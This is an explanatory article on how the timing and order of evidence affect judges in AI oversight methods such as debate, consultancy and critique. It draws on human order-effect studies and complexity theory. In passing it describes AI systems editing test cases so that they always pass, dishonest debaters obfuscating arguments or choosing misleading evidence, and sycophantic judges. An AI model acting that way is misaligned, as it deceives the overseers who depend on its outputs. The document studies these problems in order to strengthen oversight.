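# Sequential and Simultaneous Presentation of Evidence to Judges in AI Oversight

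## The four timing choices in a judging protocol

Many methods for training and checking AI systems depend on a judge, a person or model that reads competing claims and gives a verdict or score. The claims may be two answers to one question, the two sides of a debate, or an answer and an objection to it. Researchers usually call the presentation simultaneous if the claims reach the judge together and sequential if they arrive one after another. These labels are too coarse for designing a method because they cover four decisions, most of which a designer can make separately. Two researchers who both write "sequential" may have changed different things.

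### The protocols and their judges

Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker judge accurately supervise a more capable AI system. These methods are needed when the system's work can't be tested automatically, or when the system can cheat the test. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives an example from software engineering in which AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the test cases so that they always pass, without solving the actual problem. A careful reader might catch this, but even an expert has trouble directly judging the full output of an autonomous system, which is the reason for the idea of using AI systems to help the judge.

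In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, and later versions mostly keep its outline. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) assign two models, Alice and Bob, opposing answers to a question. The models argue for three rounds, then the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, usually while the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes consultancy as a baseline for debate. Because a consultant may be assigned the wrong answer, Kenton and colleagues run each question twice, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once with it defending the incorrect one.

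In a critique, one system proposes an answer and another assesses it for the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can agree or disagree with the proposed solution. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests two instructions for a critic of mathematics solutions: confirm sound work and attack only material flaws, or present the strongest evidence against whatever the proposer wrote. Both papers call this debate, but the critic has no rival answer to defend, and the judge decides only whether the proposed answer is right.

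Verdicts matter most when developers use them to train a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method in its title into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model, which stands in for the people who made the comparisons. A language model can also replace those people directly. Lambert reprints a prompt for such an AI judge, in which the judge receives the user's question, answer A and answer B in one input and must give a short explanation followed by a verdict for A, B or a tie.

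Using an AI judge to supply the training reward is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Kenton and colleagues (2026) sample their judge eight times per exchange. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A judge that favoured whichever claim came last would pass that bias on to the model with each training update.

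### Four choices and one dispute

For example, two speakers might disagree about whether Rome or New York lies farther north. The speaker for Rome, who is right, argues that Rome lies at about 41.9 degrees north and New York at about 40.7. The speaker for New York argues that it has snow most winters and Rome hardly ever does. The judge knows neither latitude by heart.

One decision is what the speakers can see. With simultaneous turns, both write each round without seeing the other's contribution to that round. The judge gets the latitudes and the snow, but neither speaker can reply to the other's point until the next round, if there is one. With sequential turns, the second speaker sees the first speaker's contribution to the same round before writing. If the New York speaker opens, the Rome speaker can give the latitudes and also help the judge by explaining that snow is a poor guide,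 because the Mediterranean keeps Rome's winters mild while New York gets cold air from the interior of a continent.

But suppose the Rome speaker goes first. The New York speaker may then write that 40.7 is the latitude of the harbour and that the city itself reaches past 42 degrees. This is false, but in a final round the Rome speaker cannot reply. Kenton and colleagues (2024) describe the same asymmetry in their set-up, where Bob can rebut Alice's last argument but she cannot rebut his. The second-speaker advantage is the extra chance of winning from speaking last in a round.

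Protocols can mix the two styles. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the critic reads the proposer's answer before taking a stance on it, and then both write each round of speeches without seeing what the other writes in that round. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) treats visibility within the round as the key distinction between its protocols. It compares one in which speakers can see contributions from the same round with one in which second-round contributions can draw only on those from the first round.

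How the claims reach the judge is separate from how the speakers take turns. Side-by-side presentation puts all the competing claims into one input before the judge answers. Follow-up presentation introduces a competing claim in a later turn, after the judge has already given or seen an answer. Speakers who took turns can still have their words presented side by side, as in the Alice and Bob debates, where the judge reads a finished transcript under either turn style. Answers written independently can also be presented as a follow-up. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) collects answers that different models gave independently to the same question and pairs those that disagree. In the conversational version, a model has given one answer and a user then replies with the other. In the other version, both answers appear in a single turn and the same model selects the more accurate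 one.

Another choice is when the judge responds. In a step-by-step response, the judge states its belief after each piece of evidence, while in an end-of-sequence response it does so once, after all the evidence. A step-by-step judge might put the chance that Rome is the right answer at 86 per cent after the latitudes and at 75 per cent after the snow, where an end-of-sequence judge would report only the second figure. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths) studies this choice. Some designs fall in between. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), individual judges choose a statement and give a confidence from 0 to 100 before reading a debate and again afterwards, with no question between the speeches. The choice is partly constrained by how the evidence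 is presented, since a judge that receives everything in one input cannot report what it believed halfway through.

The remaining choice is who makes the claims. Suppose the judge has answered "Rome" and cited the latitudes, and a user objects that New York has more snow. The two arguments are the same as before, but the judge now has a position to keep or give up. It may stand by its answer merely because the answer is its own, or give way out of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whatever the merits. These pressures work against each other, so a judge that holds firm may still be influenced by both.

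Researchers have separated authorship from other factors in several ways. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) records a model's first answer and replays it before some advice. The same wording appears sometimes as the model's own previous turn and sometimes as another participant's solution. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ask a model which of two latitudes belongs to a city, then give it advice from a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy. The first answer stays visible in half of the conditions and is replaced by the letters "xx" in the other half.

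Whether the judge wrote an earlier answer itself can matter even when nobody objects to anything. Armstrong (2026) observes in *Written Once, Read Differently* that a model grading items one after another has its earlier outputs in view when it produces the next. With a step-by-step response, the judge therefore sees its own earlier answers at every step after the first.

The table follows the Rome dispute through the main combinations.

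| Arrangement | What the judge reads, in order | When the judge answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous turns, side by side | The question, the latitudes and the snow argument in one input; neither speaker mentions the other's point | Once, after both |
| Sequential turns with Rome second, side by side | The question, the snow argument, then the latitudes with a reply about snow, all in one input | Once, after both |
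| Two outside claims, step by step | The question and the latitudes; in a later turn, the snow argument | After the latitudes and again after the snow |
| Follow-up to another participant's answer | The question and someone else's answer, "Rome", with the latitudes; in a later turn, the snow argument | Once, after the snow |
| Follow-up to the judge's own answer | The question alone; after the judge has answered "Rome" with the latitudes, a user's snow argument | Before the challenge and again after it |
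| The judge's own answer as a candidate | The question, the judge's earlier text and the snow argument in one input | Once more, after both |

Kim and Khashabi compare the arrangements in the last two rows of the table. Moving from one to the other changes how the claims are delivered, turns the judge's text into a previous turn, and has a conversation partner make the rival claim. If the two arrangements produce different verdicts, a designer can conclude that at least one of these changes matters, but not which.

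### What "simultaneous" means for a language model

A language model reads its input as an ordered string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the usual design, it can draw on earlier tokens when it processes each token, but not on later ones, so it can't look back and forth between two texts as a person can with two sheets of paper. If the latitudes come first, the model can use them when it processes the snow argument, but it can't use the snow argument when it processes the latitudes. Only what the model writes after both, whether a bare verdict or reasoning that leads to one, can draw on the two together.

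Any prompt that contains two claims must put one before the other. Even with simultaneous turns, Kenton and colleagues (2024) always place Alice's argument before Bob's in the transcript. So when researchers write that a language model received two claims simultaneously, they can only mean that both claims were in one input and that the model gave no answer between them.

When a user sends a follow-up in an ordinary chat, the software gives the model the whole conversation as context for its new reply: the question, the model's first answer and the user's objection, with markers that show who wrote each part. The model receives both claims, as it would if they were presented together, along with its earlier answer and the authorship labels. A designer can edit that answer and those labels. Kumaran and colleagues can therefore measure a model's confidence in its first answer and then hide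 the answer from it, which they point out nobody can do with human participants. A human judge who gives an early opinion remembers it, but the designer of a protocol with a model judge can choose whether the model sees its earlier opinion.

### Order effects and the value of a reply

In principle the order in which a judge reads the same texts should not matter. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence ought to change belief, multiplies the odds:

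final odds = starting odds × force of the first argument × force of the second argument

Suppose the judge starts at even odds, the latitudes favour Rome by six to one, and the snow favours New York by two to one. If the judge sees the latitudes first, the odds on Rome rise to six to one (86 per cent) and then fall to three to one (75 per cent). If the judge sees the snow first, they fall to one to two (33 per cent) and then rise to the same three to one. A judge who reports after each piece of evidence would give a different interim figure in each order, but the same final figure.

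Real judges may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they see the evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which draws on the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, distinguishes primacy, the extra influence of the earliest evidence, from recency, the extra influence of the latest. A judge who ended at 85 per cent for Rome when the latitudes came first and at 65 per cent when they came last would show primacy. If the figures were reversed, the judge would show recency.

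Position bias is a judge's preference for a claim because of where it appears, regardless of what it says. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it, in language models that compare answers, as favouring a response for its location in the prompt rather than its quality. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) distinguishes this from a second use of the term, in which a model gives more weight to certain parts of its input regardless of their content. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* uses the term in this second sense, for models that overemphasize the beginning or end of a document and neglect the middle. The distinction matters in practice because a judge might weigh the latitudes and the snow evenly and still pick whichever answer came first whenever it could not decide.

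These are reasons to keep the speakers apart and treat them alike, but replies are useful too. A judge who knows no geography and reads only the two opening remarks has little to go on, and may well find the snow convincing until someone explains it. Kenton and colleagues (2026) say they added turns because each one is an opportunity to expose flaws in the other side's reasoning. In one variant, they let the proposer rebut the critique, which gives the proposer the last word and leaves the rebuttal unanswered. Any order of speaking may favour one side. Simultaneous turns avoid that inequality between the speakers, but they leave both final statements unanswered, and the judge still has to read one of them first.

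The swap test is a fairly simple check on the effect of reading order. The judge considers the same claims in both orders, and the designer compares the verdicts. The test suits arguments that the speakers wrote without seeing each other's. With sequential turns, a reply makes little sense before the remark it answers, so the speakers have to hold the debate again with their places exchanged. The judge then considers different arguments, and a change of verdict may be a good response to them.

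## How the order of evidence changes human judgment

### The Bayesian benchmark

In the Rome dispute, a judge who followed Bayes' rule ended at the same odds whichever argument came first. The rule requires this for any fixed body of evidence. In the notation of *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012), p(H | A B) must equal p(H | B A), where H is the hypothesis, A and B are two pieces of evidence, and the vertical bar means "given".

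This holds even when one piece of evidence depends on the other. Suppose an eyewitness's account favours guilt by four to one. A friend who knows the story only from the eyewitness also testifies, and the friend's account alone would favour guilt by two to one. If the friend testifies second, the account adds nothing and the odds stay at four to one. If the friend testifies first, the jury moves to two to one, and the eyewitness then doubles the odds to four to one. The same testimony can properly shift the odds more in one position than in another, as long as the final odds are the same.

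The benchmark applies only while the body of evidence stays fixed, and sometimes the order is itself informative. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) note in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* that prosecutors may withhold evidence and reveal it later as a tactic. A juror who suspects this could reasonably draw an inference from the delay. Counting the order as evidence in every case would make any order effect compatible with Bayes' rule, but Wojciechowski and colleagues object that this is an explanation after the fact, since it doesn't predict when to expect primacy, recency or neither. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) presents a more specific Bayesian model, in which the order of two questions matters because the respondent believes beforehand that they are correlated.

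Bayes' rule also requires a judge's latest belief to sum up all the earlier information that bears on the next update. Sarnoff calls this requirement prior sufficiency in *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (2025). If the signals are independent, a judge whose belief has risen to 70 per cent should respond to the next signal exactly as someone told to start at 70 per cent would.

### The belief-adjustment model

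The best-known account of how people depart from this benchmark is the belief-adjustment model, which Hogarth and Einhorn set out in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). A person treats their current belief as an anchor and adjusts it when new evidence arrives:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the belief after the kth piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sₖ₋₁ is the belief just before it. s(xₖ) is the strength the person sees in the evidence, R is a reference point they compare that strength with, and wₖ is a weight between 0 and 1.

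The reference point, R, depends on how the person understands the task. In evaluation mode, they judge whether each piece of evidence supports or opposes the hypothesis, so strengths run from −1 to +1 and R is zero. In estimation mode, they treat each piece as suggesting a value for the answer, so strengths run from 0 to 1 and R is their current belief. A person whose belief is 0.8 will raise it in evaluation mode after seeing mildly favourable evidence, but will lower it in estimation mode if the same evidence suggests a value of 0.6.

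Estimation amounts to keeping a running average. *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series* (Schlottmann, 2018) gives an everyday example. If we already know that someone is nice, another nice detail changes our view less than an unkind one.

Later researchers have also changed the reference point in evaluation tasks. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant in which an argument must exceed a minimum acceptable strength. An argument that favours the hypothesis but falls short of that minimum can lower belief in the hypothesis, so an advocate might do better to leave the argument out.

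The weights produce what Hogarth and Einhorn call a contrast effect. They take one of two forms:

- if s(xₖ) ≤ R, then wₖ = α × Sₖ₋₁
- if s(xₖ) > R, then wₖ = β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁)

The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, stand for the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) apply the model to asset valuation in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*. They explain that as the current belief grows, negative information reduces it more and positive information increases it less.

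With a step-by-step response, the person applies the equation once per piece of evidence. With an end-of-sequence response, they can combine the pieces first and adjust only once:

Sₖ = S₀ + wₖ × [s(x₁, …, xₖ) − R]

For example, a judge in evaluation mode has full sensitivity, so α and β are both 1. The judge starts at 0.5 and reads two equally strong pieces of evidence, +0.6 and −0.6.

| Procedure | After the first piece | Final belief |
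|---|---|---|
| Step by step, plus then minus | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Step by step, minus then plus | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |
| One adjustment to the net evidence | None | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.50 |

In both step-by-step rows, the first piece of evidence moves the judge's belief by 0.30 and the second moves it by 0.48, which is a recency effect. The second piece has a larger effect because favourable evidence leaves belief with further to fall, and unfavourable evidence leaves it with further to rise. With full sensitivity, the final beliefs under the two orders differ by the product of the two strengths (here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), whatever the starting belief.

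The order effect here comes entirely from the contrast weights. If the weight stayed at 0.5, as in the simplest version that *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes, the judge would gain 0.30 and lose 0.30 in either order. Order also makes no difference in evaluation mode when all the evidence points the same way. Each favourable piece then closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to certainty, and the fractions left over multiply to the same product in any order.

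For mixed evidence, the model's predictions depend on the response mode, the complexity of the task and the length of the series.

| Task | Step-by-step response | End-of-sequence response |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, short series | Recency | Primacy |
| Complex, short series | Recency | Recency |
| Long series, simple or complex | A pull towards primacy | A pull towards primacy |

*Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, by Qiao and Lagnado, explains the distinction between the first two rows. A simple task has a single item for each piece of evidence and a reasonably familiar subject, while a complex one involves a lot of information or unfamiliar material. Because holding complex evidence in mind until the end takes effort, Hogarth and Einhorn expect people to revise their judgment after each piece even when nobody asks for interim answers, which brings back the recency effect. In a long series, people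 tire and give less weight to later evidence.

The primacy effect in the top right-hand cell depends on an assumption beyond the end-of-sequence equation, for example that the first piece of evidence becomes the anchor or gets extra weight when the person combines the pieces. The equation alone yields no order effect if the person weighs all the pieces evenly.

### Conflicting evidence, training and expertise

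*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* reports figures from a 1998 experiment in which Bergus and colleagues asked 315 physicians to estimate the probability that a woman had an infection. Based on her complaint alone, their estimate was 0.67. One group then read her history and physical examination findings, which raised the estimate to 0.78, followed by the laboratory results, which lowered it to 0.51. The other group read the laboratory results first, which lowered the estimate to 0.44, and then the history and examination findings, which raised it to 0.59. The group that read the laboratory results last ended with the lower estimate, which is consistent with a recency effect, where later evidence has more influence.

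The contrast weights describe these averages fairly well. In evaluation mode, a given piece of negative evidence should remove a fixed share of the person's current belief. The laboratory results removed about 34 per cent when they came first and about 35 per cent when they came last. The fit is looser for the history and examination, which closed 33 per cent of the distance to certainty when they came first and 27 per cent when they came second.

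This recency effect has not always replicated. Wojciechowski and colleagues report that Heard, Rakow and Foulsham returned to the medical task in 2018 with different presentation formats and found no order effect. Heard's team suggested that the initial judgment Bergus's team requested may have served as an anchor. If so, asking for that judgment caused part of the recency effect.

Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, tested the model's central prediction, that recency should appear when the evidence conflicts. They found a recency effect, and it was larger when the two pieces of evidence differed more in subjective value, as the product rule in the worked example implies. The effect persisted even after training designed to help people understand the task and assess the evidence.

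But when Tubbs and colleagues compared the same people across conditions, the size of the order effect depended on the difference in strength between the two pieces of evidence, even when both pointed the same way. In evaluation mode, the model predicts no effect in that case. A person who keeps a running average would show one, since weak support pulls the average down when it follows strong support. The participants may therefore have been estimating rather than evaluating, as assumed in the theory. This makes the model harder to apply, because it is hard to know beforehand which mode a judge will adopt.

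Practice with feedback did not remove the effect either. In the three experiments of *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants learned over a series of trials how a plane's route and identification related to whether it was hostile or commercial. Their beliefs still generally followed Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions. Order can even affect experienced professionals more than inexperienced ones. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that the order of information affected experienced tax professionals' views of ambiguous tax treatments, but their client's preference did not. Inexperienced professionals were influenced by the client's preference and not by the order.

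Wojciechowski and colleagues tested the effect of evidence order on 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training in Poland. Participants read summaries of six real criminal cases. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and the order varied between participants. Participants rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10 after reading both parts. For three of their six cases, they also gave a rating after the first part.

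The part that came last had more influence on the final rating (p < .001), and the researchers found no reliable difference between the professions in this effect. Giving an interim rating after the first part moved the final rating further in the direction of the second part. For instance, the exonerating part had more effect on people who had first rated the incriminating part than on those who had only read it. The participants read the booklets at home, so nobody could check that they kept to the order, but a follow-up study in a laboratory reproduced both effects in its first phase.

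Wojciechowski and colleagues had predicted the effect of the interim rating from a quantum model of judgment, which uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics but not its physics. In this model, giving an answer changes the state of mind that the answer reports. An unsure juror who answers "guilty" moves fully to that position and starts from there when the next evidence arrives. Under Bayes' rule, stating a belief doesn't change it, because the statement adds no evidence. The belief-adjustment model has no separate term for the effect of answering either, though asking for an interim rating might encourage people to process the evidence step by step.

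Average order effects can also hide differences between people. Sarnoff asked participants to guess which of two hidden states was true from four signals, each correct with a fixed probability (0.6 or 0.8 in the baseline versions). They reported a belief after every signal. In the most important sequences, three signals agreed and one conflicted, and the position of the conflicting signal varied. Between a quarter and a third of participants showed order dependence. Their belief in the state that most signals supported was 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last, and they often ended up favouring the other state. The remaining participants showed no order effect in almost all cases.

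That majority still broke Bayes' rule in another way. Sarnoff compared how they updated a belief they had reached during a sequence with how they updated the same belief when the experimenter supplied it. Their updated beliefs were more extreme in the sequence, by up to 15 percentage points in some conditions. Judging evidence step by step can therefore distort a belief even when reversing the order would show no difference.

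### Legal fact-finding under both response modes

Qiao and Lagnado point out that UK criminal procedure allows the defendant to speak last, whereas in the US the government both opens and closes the final arguments. To see whether the order matters, they wrote a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother tried over the deaths of her two infant sons. Their version had four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence.

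In Qiao and Lagnado's first study, 81 people gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after every piece of evidence. The average final probability was 67 per cent when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48 per cent when the defence's came last. The verdicts also depended on the order. Another 78 people answered only after each complete set of four pieces, and the study found no reliable effect of order on either measure for them. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second as a whole. The averages were 61 per cent with the prosecution last and 55 per cent with the defence last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

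The step-by-step result fits the belief-adjustment model, but the end-of-sequence result does not. A criminal case of this kind counts as a complex task with a short series, so the model predicts recency in both response modes. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that the case may not have been complex enough to make people switch to adjusting piece by piece. But if the task was simple, the model predicts primacy in end-of-sequence responses, and they did not find primacy either. Samples of this size could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

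Schlottmann found a similar split with much simpler evidence. Eighty children aged about six and nine helped Santa judge how good a child in a story had been, or judged how much treasure lay hidden in a city. They saw four cards one at a time, each with a gold star or a black dot. The latest card strongly influenced their answers when they updated after every card, especially among the younger children, but they showed no recency when they answered only at the end. This argues against forgetting as the explanation, because children who had forgotten the early cards would show recency in both conditions.

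Qiao and Lagnado's study also helps explain the recency effect. At every stage, they asked participants how likely the new evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were not. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate what each participant's next belief should be, given these answers and the participant's previous belief. In the step-by-step group, the calculated and stated beliefs did not differ reliably at any single stage, yet final beliefs differed by 19 points depending on the order of the evidence. People seem to have updated reasonably from the strengths they reported, but to have judged the same evidence as stronger or weaker depending on when they read it.

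The people who answered after complete sets of evidence were less consistent with their own assessments of it. When the defence came last, they put the probability of guilt at 50 per cent, while their assessments implied 63 per cent. In the second study the figures were 55 and 70 per cent. Waiting until the end removed the visible order effect but did not make the judgments more Bayesian, which a comparison of the two orders alone would not have shown.

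The results of the two legal experiments also conflict. In Qiao and Lagnado's end-of-sequence condition, participants gave one judgment after the first side's evidence and another after the second side's. Wojciechowski and colleagues used the same schedule when they asked for an interim rating, and found that it strengthened recency. The studies differ in their cases, participants and questions, any of which might explain the conflict. An interim judgment between two sides does not have a dependable effect across studies, and it is unclear whether one "step" should mean a sentence, a document or a whole case.

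### Early leanings and stories

Some research finds primacy where the belief-adjustment model would predict recency. In *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (2007), Bond, Carlson and colleagues attribute part of this primacy to how people interpret information. People form a tentative preference from the first information they receive and then read later information as more favourable to that preference than it is. In an earlier study that the paper describes, researchers ordered facts about two brands so that the first facts favoured one of them, and roughly 70 per cent of participants chose that brand. Bond and colleagues' own three experiments showed that the distortion also occurs when people evaluate a single product.

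Distortion works against the contrast effect. If the judge in the worked example has reached a belief of 0.80, the contrast weight gives the opposing evidence a large effect. But a judge who already leans towards the hypothesis may rate that evidence at −0.3 when a fresh reader would rate it at −0.6. The final belief is then 0.56, above the starting point, and the order effect changes from recency to primacy. Both effects could occur in the same person, which may be one reason experiments on order disagree so much.

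The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors build a story that explains the evidence through causes and effects, instead of keeping a running total, and that the verdict depends on this story. Suppose a jury hears that a man owed money, that a neighbour saw him near a burgled house and that he paid off his debt the next day. The repayment alone proves nothing, but it becomes damaging once a juror connects it to the debt and the burglary. The strength of an item therefore depends on its place in the story, whereas in the belief-adjustment model each item has a strength that the juror adds to or subtracts from a current belief.

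The order in which the two sides present their cases should matter little to someone who judges at the end, because a story depends on how events are connected. But how evidence is arranged within a case can matter a good deal. Pennington and Hastie found that jurors reached stronger and more confident conclusions, in line with the bulk of the evidence, when they received the evidence in the order of the story. Arranging it by legal issue made the story harder to build.

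The story account fits Qiao and Lagnado's end-of-sequence results better than the belief-adjustment model does. It can also explain why those participants departed from Bayes' rule, since people who want a coherent story may forget or play down items that don't fit. In a related 2008 study by Lagnado and Harvey, mock jurors apparently treated items of evidence as a group. When one item was discredited, they also trusted an earlier, unrelated item less, especially if both supported the same conclusion.

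Qiao and Lagnado did not set out to decide between the two accounts, though, and they did not ask participants what story they had in mind. A person who added up all the evidence evenly at the end would also be unaffected by its order. The two accounts may also describe different situations, with frequent questions encouraging a running total and a single final question encouraging a story.

### Speaking order in a study of AI debates

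These experiments mostly used fixed statements, whereas speakers in a debate can answer each other. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) at Brown University tested people as judges of such exchanges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. For each of four detective stories with known solutions, two language models accused different suspects, one of whom was the actual culprit. The models took turns, each giving an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The 369 participants, who had not read the original stories, read the six turns in sequence and could give their single verdict only after marking every turn as read. They earned a small bonus for a correct answer.

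The study was mainly about rhetoric, but it also found a large difference by speaking order. Participants identified the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent of the time when that side spoke second (p < .001). They had only two options, so when the culprit's accuser spoke second, they chose the innocent suspect accused by the first speaker 59 per cent of the time. The first speaker therefore won most of the time, whether right or wrong, even though the second speaker had the last word.

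Taken at face value, this result shows primacy, whereas the belief-adjustment model predicts recency for a complex task with a short series of evidence and a single judgment at the end. Distortion could explain the result if participants settled on a suspect early and interpreted later evidence to fit that choice. The story account could also explain it if we add an assumption about the first speaker, who introduced the case to people who knew nothing about it and may have supplied the story into which they fitted everything else.

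However, the design makes it hard to separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories. Liu and colleagues fixed the order within each story, so the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. The comparison between 63 and 41 per cent is therefore also a comparison between two pairs of stories. If the culprit was easier to identify in the first pair, the same gap could appear with no order effect. Such a difference is plausible because the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most often thought guilty, and that suspect may have been more convincing in some stories than in others.

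Having hundreds of participants does not solve this problem, because they judged only four stories between them. Liu and colleagues also report that participants chose the side using a rhetorical manipulation 67 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 50 per cent when it spoke second. This comparison has the same weakness, because the same suspect's accuser spoke first in every version of a given story. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to run each story again with the other side speaking first.

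## Why letting speakers answer each other matters in theory

The order effects described so far are a drawback of presenting evidence in sequence. The benefit is that a speaker can tailor a reply to the opponent's argument, so the judge may need to read much less to reach the right verdict. Theorists have studied this benefit using idealised judges. Replies help in complexity theory and in one economic model of debate, but in another economic model they can leave the judge knowing less.

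### Debate as a game with a limited judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time. Bob can reply that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each speaker attacks a weak point in what the other has just said, so the debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and the judge never sees a full list of considerations for every destination.

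To analyse this mathematically, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one speaker can give H a supporting message to check, it can answer those in NP. Now let Alice argue for "yes" with a message x, and let Bob reply for "no" with a message y. The correct answer to the question q is "yes" exactly when

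∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a message Alice can send that makes the judge accept for all replies Bob could give. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

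Counting prime numbers shows how replies help the judge. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below about a trillion, and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about 40 halvings they are arguing over a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and do that one test. If Bob had to write his messages without seeing Alice's, he would not know which half to challenge.

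*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate such a judge has to read. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three of Alice's values. For a computation with m steps, that is log₂(m) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps.

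These results assume that an honest speaker can find the error. In practice, a dishonest speaker might give an argument so tangled that an equally capable opponent cannot locate the flaw, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a protocol that deals with some of these cases. Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 published papers support an assumption, and cites 66 that she says do. If there is really no majority, at least 17 of those 66 do not support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one by checking one at random. A few repetitions will probably catch her. But if she claims that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false one would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small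 errors.

### The image experiment

Irving and colleagues also tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. When the pixels were chosen at random instead, the judge identified 48.2 per cent of digits from four pixels and 59.4 per cent from six.

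In one version, the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel was shown. In the other, the liar did not have to name one and won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The table shows the honest player's win rate.

| Pixels revealed | Who moved first | Liar not committed | Liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
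| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Commitment raised the honest player's win rate from 59.7 to 85.2 per cent with four pixels, and from 74.4 to 88.9 per cent with six, averaged over who moved first. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded, so the gain did not come from making the liar pick a digit at random. The honest player still had to defeat all nine lies, but it knew which one it was answering in each game and could choose its pixels accordingly. Without commitment, one set of pixels had to rule out all nine at once.

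Commitment also made the order of moves less important. The honest player did better moving second in every condition, but by 14 to 17 percentage points without commitment and about 3 with it. Irving and colleagues explain that seeing the opponent's latest move cannot hurt, because the second player can always ignore it. In this game, stating both answers at the start gave the honest player much of the benefit of a reply without giving much advantage to whoever moved last. Verbal arguments may behave differently because speakers can lie in them, and because the players in this game could search for good moves with full access to the judge.

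### One round, with and without a reply

Complexity theory can also compare sequential and simultaneous turns directly. If the "yes" speaker writes first and the "no" speaker replies, a one-round debate can settle the problems in a class called Σ₂P. If the "no" speaker writes first, the class is Π₂P. When neither sees the other's message, the class is S₂P, which Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*, define by two conditions:

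- if the correct answer is "yes", the "yes" speaker has a message that wins against every message from the other side
- if the correct answer is "no", the "no" speaker has such a message

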